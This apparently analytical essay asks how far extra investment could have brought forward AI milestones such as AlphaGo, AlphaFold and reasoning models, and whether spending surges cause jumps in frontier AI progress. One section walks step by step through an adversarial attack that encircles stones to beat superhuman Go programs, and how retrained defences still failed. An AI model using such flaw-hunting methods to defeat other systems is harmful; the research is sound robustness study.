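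These prices are for a team in 2006 that already had the methods of 2019 and made no mistakes. Wu's paper alone describes ten test runs of about two days each. If each used 20 GPUs, together they took 9,600 GPU-hours, over three quarters as much as the main run. A team that had to discover the methods would have needed many more test runs. If the whole project took ten times as much computation as the final run, it would have cost about $5 million to $14 million in 2006.

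Speed would also have been a problem. Epoch AI found that GPU speed doubled every 2.31 years, so a typical GPU from 2006 was about 49 times slower than one from 2019. Finishing KataGo's run in 19 days would have taken about 1,300 of the older GPUs. On 27 of them, it would have taken more than two and a half years, which is too slow to try many designs. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, did not exist until 2007.

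Brundage suggested in early 2016 that the AlphaGo project had perhaps only just begun to make sense, given the progress in hardware. He thought that a superhuman program would probably have been impossible ten or twenty years earlier, even with the same algorithms. For 1996 this is hard to dispute, but for 2006 it depends on which algorithms he meant:

- AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run would have cost about 22 times its 2017 price, or $200 million to $780 million.
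- Training the first AlphaGo would have cost $440,000 to $1.3 million. To play as fast as it did on eight GPUs, where it was already at professional level, it would have needed about 120.
- KataGo's run would have cost about as much as training the first AlphaGo, but for a much stronger program.

A company could have paid for the second or third of these, so hardware prices alone did not delay a strong Go program until 2015. But Brundage was largely right in an indirect way, because hardware also influenced when the methods appeared. Researchers needed fast GPUs to train deep networks in a reasonable time.

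He also pointed out that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, faster hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. By the same reasoning, earlier investment could have made progress much smoother, even if it had brought the final result forward by only a year. A team already working on Go in 2012 would probably have released several versions of intermediate strength as its networks and computers improved.

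### How many protein structures did AlphaFold 2 need?

For proteins, the most obvious obstacle to earlier success may have been a lack of data. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta, AlQuraishi and colleagues tested how much data AlphaFold 2's design required. They rebuilt the program, trained it from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. They then retrained it on random samples of the roughly 132,000 distinct protein chains in the full training set.

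The table gives accuracy as *lDDT*, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby parts of the protein. It also shows when the Protein Data Bank reached each size, counting first all entries, from RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*, and then only distinct sequences, also from RCSB PDB.

| Chains used for training | Accuracy (lDDT) | Year, all entries | Year, distinct sequences |
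|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 1993 | 1994 |
| 2,000 | between 0.64 and 0.81 | 1994 | 1997 |
| 2,500 | between 0.64 and 0.81 | 1994 | 1998 |
| 5,000 | between 0.64 and 0.81 | 1997 | 2000 |
| 10,000 | above 0.81 | 1999 | 2004 |
| about 132,000 | 0.83 | 2017 | not by 2025 |

The correct year probably lies between those in the last two columns. The count of all entries includes many duplicates. The count of distinct sequences counts proteins that are 95% identical as one, which is stricter than Ahdritz and colleagues' count. The archive had 10,000 suitable chains by about 1999 to 2004, and with that many the program did almost as well as with the full set.

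Even a model trained on 1,000 chains scored slightly higher than the 0.62 that AlphaFold 1 achieved at the 2018 contest. That comparison is loose, because the scores come from different proteins. The scores in the table also come from short training runs. A fully trained version reached 0.90, and the briefly trained ones failed to learn some of the rarer local shapes in proteins.

A random sample of today's archive is also more varied than the archive of 2000 was. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the effect of variety by removing whole *topologies*, groups of proteins whose parts are arranged and connected in a similar way, from the training data. Training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the topologies worked less well than training on 5,000 random chains. On a common set of test proteins, accuracy fell from 0.81 with all the available topologies to 0.79 with half of them, 0.68 with a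 tenth and 0.57 with a twentieth. So the real archive of 2000 would probably have given worse results than the table implies. These findings also support the defenders of the structural genomics programmes.

### Were there enough protein sequences?

The retrained versions of AlphaFold 2 learned from fewer structures, but for each protein they could still compare related sequences from modern databases, which no team could have had in 2004. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and improves little with more than about 100.

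Sequence databases grew quickly in those years because reading DNA became much cheaper. *Protein interface classification by evolutionary analysis* reports that 27% of its test proteins had at least ten sufficiently close but distinct relatives in the archived 2003 version of one large database, and 65% did in the 2012 version. *Accurate Classification of Biological and non-Biological Interfaces in Protein Crystal Structures* applied a stricter standard, which requires more relatives for longer proteins. By that standard, 78% of a set of proteins had enough relatives in the 2011 databases and 92% did in the 2016 databases.

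Both tests used proteins with known structures, which tend to be well studied and so may have more known relatives than most proteins. *Co-evolution techniques are reshaping the way we do structural bioinformatics* cites a less favourable estimate, that only about a quarter of protein families had enough sequences for co-evolution methods to work reliably. Researchers later used DNA from environmental samples to predict structures for another 614 families. None of these percentages is based on AlphaFold 2's threshold of about 30 sequences, but together they suggest a similar program would have worked for a minority of proteins in the early 2000s and for many more by about 2012.

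Co-evolution methods could have come much sooner. In *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, Marks and colleagues (2011) noted that their method did not require the powerful computers of the day. They tested how much earlier it could have worked by applying it to four proteins, using 20 releases of a sequence database from the previous 13 years. The typical error fell below 4 ångströms with the sequences of 2002 for Ras, a protein involved in cell growth, but not until those of 2009 for RNase H.

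Four proteins are a small sample, and the prediction for Ras temporarily got worse again as more sequences came in, so the 2002 result may have been partly luck. Still, this is the best evidence that more researchers could have brought a result in this field forward by many years. The field lacked a statistical method, which people working on proteins eventually supplied. Five years sooner seems plausible for proteins with many known relatives.

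### Chips, attention and the lost decades

Computing power would have been a bigger obstacle for AlphaFold 2 than for co-evolution. Ahdritz and colleagues trained their version of AlphaFold 2 on 44 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for about 50,000 GPU-hours in total, which would cost $50,000 to $150,000 at the assumed prices. If those are prices for 2021, the same computation would have cost $1.1 million to $3.3 million in 2010, which a drug company could have afforded. A team could also have compared designs without training each one fully, because the program reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Those hours would have cost $33,000 to $100,000 in 2010.

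Memory might have been harder to overcome than price. Each A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory, and the program processed one protein fragment per GPU during training. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that GPU memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which implies about 5 gigabytes for a comparable chip in 2010. A team would have had to make the network smaller or split it across several chips.

But in 2010 nobody had the kind of network that AlphaFold 2 used. It relied on attention, which dates from 2014 and became the basis of whole networks in 2017. On this account, general methods were the last part to arrive, three years before AlphaFold 2's success at the 2020 contest. DeepMind was already working on proteins throughout those three years, so a shortage of funding does not explain the delay. The available figures can't settle how much sooner the result could have come, so my estimate is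 a guess. If outside advances had come when they did, more investment might have brought AlphaFold 2's level of accuracy forward by anywhere from zero to two years.

Earlier investment could have made more of a difference for AlphaFold 1. Residual networks were available from 2015, so a larger effort that pooled the best academic methods might have reached AlphaFold 1's level one or two years before 2018.

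AlQuraishi was writing about biology as a whole when he said in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that drug companies' lack of broad basic research "may have robbed biology of decades of progress". He called structure prediction only one of several problems that the companies had neglected. Decades would be far too long as an estimate of the delay to AlphaFold. In 1998, twenty years before he wrote, the Protein Data Bank held about 3,200 distinct sequences, most proteins had few known relatives, and nobody could train a deep network of the necessary size.

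His suggestion is more convincing for work that needed none of these things, such as better statistics for co-evolution. He also observed in 2018 that the rate of new structures was not increasing, so the field could not wait for more data and would need new ideas. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded from the OpenFold experiments that a better network design can improve accuracy more than a larger dataset, which supports his view.

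### Could these fields have invented the general methods themselves?

With enough money, Go and protein researchers might have invented some deep networks themselves, although the calculation so far assumes they could only wait for them. Very few people were needed to develop Monte Carlo tree search in Go. Coulom became interested in Go in 2005, when a student he was advising wanted to write a Go program, and his program Crazy Stone won its first tournament the following year. The sampling method behind it was half a century old, and another researcher, Bruno Bouzy, had already tried it in Go without getting it to work well. If twenty people had been looking for new approaches from 2000, one of them might well have found the right combination of methods a few years sooner.

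Researchers also had some reason to try neural networks, since TD-Gammon had used one to learn backgammon. Once GPUs became easy to program in 2007, a well-funded Go team could have trained larger networks on human games without waiting for the ImageNet result of 2012.

Earlier investment might not have brought these results sooner. The leading Go programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on knowledge that strong players wrote into them by hand, and by 2004 this approach had stalled. A company that entered the field in 2000 would probably have hired the best Go programmers available and paid them to continue with the same approach. DeepMind entered after deep learning had succeeded in other areas, so it had a much better idea of where to spend its money.

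The chance that a small field will make a general discovery first is also low. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people were working on neural networks and needed three years to discover residual networks. If every researcher contributed equally, 20 more in Go would have brought the discovery forward by

$$3\times365\times\left(1-\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}020}\right)\approx11\text{ days}.$$

This probably understates what a focused team could have done, because researchers are not interchangeable and a Go team would have had its own reasons to train deeper networks. But it shows why funding an application is an inefficient way to speed up the development of the general methods it relies on.

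Protein researchers had more people and a more important problem, but even they mostly borrowed their neural networks from other fields. A large industrial laboratory for biology might have done better. AlQuraishi pointed to the technology industry as an example, where IBM had worked on speech recognition for decades. But speech recognition, too, improved dramatically only after deep learning arrived, so the example is also evidence against his argument.

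If these fields could have developed part of what they borrowed, the possible savings increase to perhaps two to five years for Go and one to four for AlphaFold 2. These ranges are judgements, and the upper ends require a sponsor to have backed neural networks before there was good evidence for them. The ranges also leave out an effect nobody can estimate, which is that a Go program that beat the champion in 2012 might have drawn money into deep learning several years sooner and so brought the general advances forward.

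## What happens to measured progress when a company leaves a field?

Most of the companies stopped competing soon after their best-known result. When the event where AlphaGo beat Ke Jie ended on 27 May 2017, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the program would play no more matches. They called the event the highest point a competitive program could reach and said the team would turn to problems such as developing new medicines, reducing energy use and creating new materials.

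OpenAI (2019) retired OpenAI Five on 15 April 2019, two days after it beat the Dota 2 world champions, though the public could still play it for four days later that week. OpenAI said it would keep using Dota 2 for research. DeepMind never formally announced that it was leaving StarCraft. In *AlphaStar* (2019), a post accompanying the *Nature* paper of 30 October, DeepMind said only that it hoped the methods would be useful elsewhere. AlphaStar played some demonstration games that November, and no later version seems to have played in public.

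DeepMind left the CASP contest after 2020 but kept working on proteins, releasing a version of AlphaFold for protein complexes in 2021 and AlphaFold 3 in 2024. John Jumper sits on CASP's advisory board. DeepMind broke up the team in 2026, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*. Scientific American reported that AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told the magazine that the breakup was "not surprising" because DeepMind had chosen the problem as a clean test of whether it could succeed.

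### Steady progress can look like a jump

Outsiders saw OpenAI Five lose to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Between those dates OpenAI kept training the same program, and its experience grew from about 10,000 years of play against itself to about 45,000. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one. In Elo, that is a lead of

$$400\times\log_{10}\left(\frac{0.999}{0.001}\right)\approx1{,}200\text{ points},$$

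or an average of 150 points a month. A graph of the two public results would show the whole gain as one step. (The true gain was probably smaller. OpenAI ran the comparison on the current edition of the game, and the earlier version had trained on an older one.)

AlphaGo's public rating rose by 1,119 points in the ten months after it beat Lee Sedol. Hassabis and Silver say the program improved continually throughout, as it played millions of games against itself. Here too, the size of the measured jump depends partly on when DeepMind chose to show the program in public.

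CASP can have the same effect without any secrecy, because it takes place only every two years. If a team goes from a first idea to a winning program between two contests, the graph will show a single jump, however many small improvements the team made.

Somebody who wants to know how fast a method improves should try to fill in the missing points behind this kind of jump. The jump still surprises competitors and governments, because nobody outside the company could see the intermediate versions. Christiano expects developers to build weaker versions first, but they may well keep those versions private.

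### When the company stops at its best-known result

AlphaGo's public record ends soon after it passed the best humans, so we can't tell from it how much stronger the program would have become. DeepMind published one more large gain, AlphaGo Zero, and then moved on. OpenAI wrote that it had built its Dota program "without hitting any fundamental performance limits", which suggests that longer training would have made it stronger.

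But OpenAI had run into trouble with the full game. It spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes instead of the 17 it used against the champions. The program reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes and was still improving, though too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI did not know why, but suspected that the network was too small, that the training games were badly matched, or that the program needed more training time to play the new heroes as well as the old ones.

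Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who blogged about the match, thought OpenAI was unlikely to add more heroes once it had no further public events planned. He also pointed out that strategies from the restricted game might not work in the full one. Because OpenAI left early, we don't know how good its program could have become at the restricted game, or whether the same approach would have worked with all 117 heroes.

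AlphaStar's last recorded results were below the level of the best human players. MaNa, one of the professionals it had beaten, said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version. DeepMind might have removed them with a few more months of training, or they might have proved hard to fix.

### The weakness nobody had looked for

Go programs had been superhuman for more than five years before researchers found a reliable way to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, an open-source program that had become superhuman on a small budget. They kept KataGo fixed so the attacker could play it repeatedly and learn its mistakes. During its search, the attacker could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

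The most effective attack went as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo fails to see that the ring is in danger until it is too late, and loses all of it.

The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It was not good at Go in general, and a human amateur could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked on other superhuman programs.

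KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The new attackers won 91% of their games against the updated KataGo, 81% against a version that had been repeatedly attacked and retrained, and 78% against a program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but none stopped a newly trained one, and most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

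AlphaGo's victories were still real. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie were trying to play good Go, and against opponents who do that, these programs are far stronger than any human. A rating based on such games doesn't measure how well a program copes with someone who studies it for flaws. AlphaGo may have had the same weakness, but DeepMind never released the program, so nobody outside the company can check.

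OpenAI invited the public to look for flaws in OpenAI Five because it already knew that its one-on-one Dota program had some. OpenAI Five lost fewer than 1% of its public games, but the test lasted only four days. The attack on KataGo needed unlimited access to the program, which the public never had with OpenAI Five.

### CASP without DeepMind

If DeepMind's effort had caused the fast progress in protein structure prediction, one might expect progress to slow after the company left. The CASP contest is the best place to check, because it continued and kept its main scores.

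DeepMind did not take part in the 2022 CASP protein structure prediction contest, but 89 labs did. The organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2023), found that all the most successful methods for single proteins used AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had made public. Academics had improved on its standard settings, and for about a third of the proteins the better methods gained at least 10 GDT_TS points over those settings. The gains came mainly from generating many more candidate structures, and often from choosing the related sequences more carefully.

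The organisers asked DeepMind about the gap between the standard program and the best entries, and the company ran the same proteins through its own program. Its results were very similar to those of the best entries, so the academics had roughly matched what DeepMind could do with that program. The published graph leaves out DeepMind's results because they were not official, and a reader who sees only the graph might think that the academics had overtaken the company.

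Overall, the best scores for single proteins were only slightly higher than in 2020. The small gain is weak evidence of how fast the methods were improving, because a better program would get much the same score. A prediction that scores about 90 already matches the measured structure as closely as errors in the measurement allow.

Protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, had more room for improvement. The share of complexes with a high-quality prediction rose from under 10% in 2020 to over 60% in 2022. This was one of the largest gains in CASP's history, and it came in the first contest after DeepMind left. But the academics achieved it largely with DeepMind's tools, which shows that a company that publishes its methods can keep speeding up a field after it stops competing.

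By 2024 the contest had grown to 110 research groups. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no further gain for single proteins. The best group did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, mostly because it made fewer bad predictions. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls predicting a single domain's overall shape nearly solved, since at least one group got it right for every target. Predictions of complexes improved moderately, though an easier set of targets may explain part of that.

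The same methods have worked less well on other problems. Deep learning was no better than traditional methods for RNA in 2022 or 2024, probably because researchers have measured far fewer RNA structures for a network to learn from. Antibodies bound to their targets were also hard to predict. The group that did best on them in 2024 succeeded in over 60% of cases. It combined AlphaFold with an older method based on physics, and according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, AlphaFold was not its main framework.

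The essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* argues that AlphaFold 2 should have been the start of continued improvement but wasn't. This criticism is hard to assess for single proteins, because CASP can no longer measure much improvement there, but it is fairer for RNA. AlQuraishi had expected something like this, saying in 2022 that "the low-hanging fruit has been picked" in Nature's *After AlphaFold*.

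### The 2026 contest

The organisers deliberately made the 2026 contest harder. CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible plateau and asks for proteins on which current methods do badly. These include very large proteins, proteins in cell membranes, and proteins with few known relatives. The organisers also withheld, at first, the number of copies of each chain in a complex.

The first results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including the overall score for single proteins. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their structures. The team adapted it to the Tianhe exascale supercomputer, so at least one academic group now has plenty of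 computing power.

Mao and Yang got their information from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team. They give rankings but no scores, and rankings can't show whether the plateau has ended. Even the scores will be hard to compare with those of 2024, because a better program can score lower on harder proteins.

### Go and StarCraft after DeepMind

Go programs kept improving after DeepMind retired AlphaGo. Other developers used the improvements DeepMind had published to build strong programs, which Hassabis and Silver had said they hoped for. Leela Zero and KataGo both overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo and have very probably passed AlphaGo Zero too, but the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is indirect because DeepMind never let outsiders play against it.

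In StarCraft, much less happened in public. The most notable successor to AlphaStar was a program from the Chinese company inspir.ai. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that it beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event, with roughly a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. DeepMind returned in 2023 with *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark for programs that learn from recorded human games, but did not use it to challenge the best players.

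No program seems to have beaten a reigning StarCraft II champion in a formal match under limits like AlphaStar's. Programs can beat some professionals, but whether they can beat the very best under fair conditions is still untested. I think this is more likely because no company has wanted to pay for another attempt than because StarCraft is especially hard for AI. AlphaStar was already a Grandmaster in 2019, and chips and training methods have improved a great deal since then.

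### How to read a graph of progress

Next to each point on such a graph, it helps to write down who was competing and with what resources. Where a line stops or goes flat, the reader should find out whether the method stopped improving, the test could no longer measure improvement, or the developers lost interest. For single proteins at CASP, the notes would look like this:

| Year | Who competed | Best scores | Note |
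|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | DeepMind and roughly 100 other teams | large jump | DeepMind enters AlphaFold 2 |
| 2022 | 89 labs, without DeepMind | slightly higher | all the best methods use AlphaFold 2 |
| 2024 | 110 research groups | almost unchanged | scores are near the limit of measurement |
| 2026 | over 100 research centres | not yet comparable | organisers choose harder proteins |

The notes show that the line is flat after 2020 mostly because of a limit of the test. Without them, it would look like the result of DeepMind's departure. A graph for StarCraft II would also go flat after 2019, but with a note that DeepMind had stopped playing.

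## Can a surge of spending still cause a jump in well-funded frontier AI?

DeepMind stopped working on StarCraft, but companies spend more on frontier AI every year. Christiano expects jumps to be rare in fields like this. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he compared AI with semiconductors, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing. Each started as an invention that worked badly and interested few people. As it improved, it became more valuable and more people looked for improvements, until no single improvement changed the industry much. In an important field, he expects people to notice a new method and invest in it well before it becomes the leading one.

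Christiano thought Yudkowsky was treating AI as if it would be like nuclear weapons, which he considered the outer limit of what was plausible. Even the atomic bomb took years and, by his count, tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of world munitions spending. Yudkowsky said the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was an equally good example. Christiano answered that people had to improve that aeroplane greatly before it mattered, and that aviation became an industry along the way.

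Yudkowsky also argued that a system can still change abruptly when many people watch it closely. Far more people watch financial markets than AI research, yet in September 2021 prices dropped sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company. He had read about those troubles several weeks earlier. Markets had also been slow to react to Covid. Christiano noted that the overall market had fallen only 1.5% over a few days, after drifting down 2.5% in the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the wider swings close to Evergrande.

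The comparison with markets is imperfect because prices can move as fast as people change their minds, while new AI systems have to be built. It is still a fair warning against assuming that rich and clever investors see everything coming. The exchange also shows that how smooth a fall looks depends on what one measures, since the whole market fell fairly smoothly but one part of it did not.

### Where does a field begin and end?

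A commenter on the debate turned this into an objection. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on balloons and airships, so whether the brothers entered a crowded field depends on whether the field was aeroplanes or flight. If a small group overtook the whole AI industry with some new technology, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that the jump was to be expected because hardly anyone had been working on that technology, and then no result could count against his view.

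Another participant thought the boundary mattered less than this suggests. They expected progress to look jumpy in a narrow field and smoother in a broad one, where jumps in different parts average out. The first commenter answered that averages can hide important advances. The Manhattan Project was a modest step when averaged across all military technology, but the small part of that technology it advanced changed the world.

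Christiano replied by defining the field by the result people want rather than the method. He would be surprised if a technology that few people worked on rapidly overtook the best existing way to do something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He accepted that this happens, but said it accounts for a minority of progress. For well-studied problems in computer science, he guessed that about 10% of progress came from big jumps. He also accepted that a private project can surprise outsiders, for example by putting in 20 person-years before announcing anything.

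This makes the claim testable, provided one chooses the task before looking at who worked on it. The claim is also probabilistic. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles within one year without first having doubled over a four-year period, at roughly 30%.

Christiano's reply does not address the commenter's second point. A field with many small improvements to find attracts more people than a field with a few large discoveries, because more of them can contribute and get paid. In that case a large number of researchers is a sign that progress has been smooth so far, and may not be the cause. The toy model leaves this out. If a few ideas matter far more than the rest, extra researchers will find them sooner, but each will still be just as large an advance.

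### How much could one company add in a year?

Christiano's forecast also relies on the practical claim that nobody will be able to multiply investment in frontier AI quickly once it is already high. Most of the figures below on current growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Those for the two companies come from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also published by Epoch AI.

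| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |

The ceiling on a surge depends on how many chips exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 16 million were operating worldwide, and the world's stock was tripling every year. Suppose OpenAI had somehow got hold of every AI chip on Earth within the following year. Its computing power would have grown by a factor of

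$$\frac{16}{1.7}\times3\approx28.$$

OpenAI's computing power was already growing fourfold a year, and at that rate a 28-fold increase takes 2.4 years. Taking all of the world's chips would therefore have put the company only 1.4 years ahead of its own trend, and taking half would have put it about 11 months ahead.

AI companies can get more chips quickly by renting them from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, and part of a second one. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic already had the equivalent of a million or more, so Colossus 1 increased its supply by less than a third. New sites can't help within a year, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

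Money is a limit too. Christiano attributed part of the progress from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020) to the company spending about 100 times as much. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and 100 times that is $5 trillion. Global investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world's output, and was using up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that pay for it.

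This comparison is a little unfair, because the hundredfold step was in the cost of one model, not the company's whole budget. A company could put more of its chips into a single training run. Epoch AI found that final runs used only a minority of research computing at three developers. A company could also train for longer, but Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027.

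The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. If the entire site worked on one model for nine months at a third of its top speed, the total would be

$$(1.5\times10^{6})\times10^{15}\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times(2.37\times10^{7}\text{ seconds})\approx1.2\times10^{28}\text{ operations}.$$

This run would be 24 times larger than that of xAI's Grok 4, the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the trend is for training compute to grow fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. A nine-month run that started in November 2026 would finish in August 2027, so it would roughly keep up with the trend.

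A company could do better by linking several sites or using less precise arithmetic, and one may already have trained something bigger than Grok 4 without publishing the figure. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, or about eight months at the current pace.

So Christiano is right that nobody can repeat the GPT-3 step in a single year, even though spending has not settled down. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is about 92 times as much at an annual rate. That increase took roughly three years, and several competitors were growing nearly as fast.

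This growth will be hard to sustain. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI suggests starting from about $1 trillion of investment in 2027. For computing power to keep quadrupling while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, reaching about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers growth like this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

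The companies' plans are still very large. Anthropic disclosed in its stock market listing documents that it plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). That equals about 14 years of spending at the late-2026 rate.

### A neglected part of a rich field

A part of the field that starts small can grow much faster than the whole, as reinforcement learning for *reasoning models* did from 2024. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pre-training. To turn it into a reasoning model, they give it difficult problems, let it work through them at length, and reward the attempts that end in a correct answer.

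OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did far better at science and mathematics than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI attributes the gain to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. Spending rose with o3, which OpenAI announced a few months later and trained with ten times as much computation as o1. That figure almost certainly counts only the reinforcement learning. If a company kept up a tenfold increase every four months, it would reach a thousandfold increase in a year.

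That was possible because the amounts were small. Developers have published little, but Epoch AI pieced together some estimates in 2025:

| Model | Operations in reinforcement learning | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |

The first two models had also learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they may have needed less reinforcement learning than a model at the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, is a better guide because it scored about as well as o1. Its reinforcement learning cost roughly $1 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions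 and then billions.

A surge like this soon runs out of room to grow. The largest training runs of the time took over 10²⁶ operations in total, about 170 times as many as DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it closes that gap in about nine months. Epoch AI predicted that reinforcement learning would catch up within about a year and could then grow only as fast as training compute in general.

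Progress did speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On one of these measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models.

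Epoch AI adds several caveats. The exact speed-up is uncertain because several other curves that bend upwards fit individual measures nearly as well. Developers also started letting models compute for longer before answering at about the same time, so the effect of reinforcement learning can't be isolated. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where companies had been trying hardest to improve. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

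The field-boundary objection is strong here. Frontier AI was one of the best-funded fields in the world in 2024, but one cheap part of it was enough to double the pace on several measures. Anyone looking at the industry's total spending would have missed this. In Christiano's favour, DeepSeek matched o1 within about four months, so OpenAI did not stay far ahead for long. OpenAI had also reportedly been working on the method since 2023, so outsiders missed at least some of the build-up, as Christiano had said they might.

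Later progress is harder to explain by a one-off surge, whose effect fades in the toy model. If reinforcement learning had caught up with the rest of training by 2026, the index should have started to flatten, but in November 2026 it was still rising by 14 points a year. Either reinforcement learning had more room to grow than Epoch AI thought, or better methods and longer computation at the time of use kept it rising.

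In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that there is almost no room left for a surge of spending to cause such a jump. Using OpenAI's published results, he calculates that increasing the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold typically brings the same gain as letting the model compute 100 times longer when it answers. He thinks companies could afford such increases only because they began from a very low base. Epoch AI replied that these data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The steady rise of the index through 2026 slightly supports Epoch AI's reply, though Ord also expected progress to continue as models computed for longer.

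### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. To see how unusual the model was, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that Mythos Preview was a step up, in an area where models were already improving rapidly.

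Mythos Preview was also ahead in general ability. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index and found that its models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. The range is wide because the result depends on where Anthropic places the bend in the trend line, and because few tests are hard enough to measure the newest model well. Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, which makes it about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend.

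No published figure links this jump to spending. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and says it interviewed the people involved, but it keeps the details secret. Outsiders guess that training took around 10²⁷ operations, which is no more than one would expect from applying the usual growth rate to Grok 4's training compute. Anthropic charged five times as much for using Mythos Preview as for its previous best model, which suggests the new model is considerably larger, though a chip shortage could also explain the price. Without knowing what the company spent, nobody can say whether Mythos Preview was ahead of an effort-adjusted trend.

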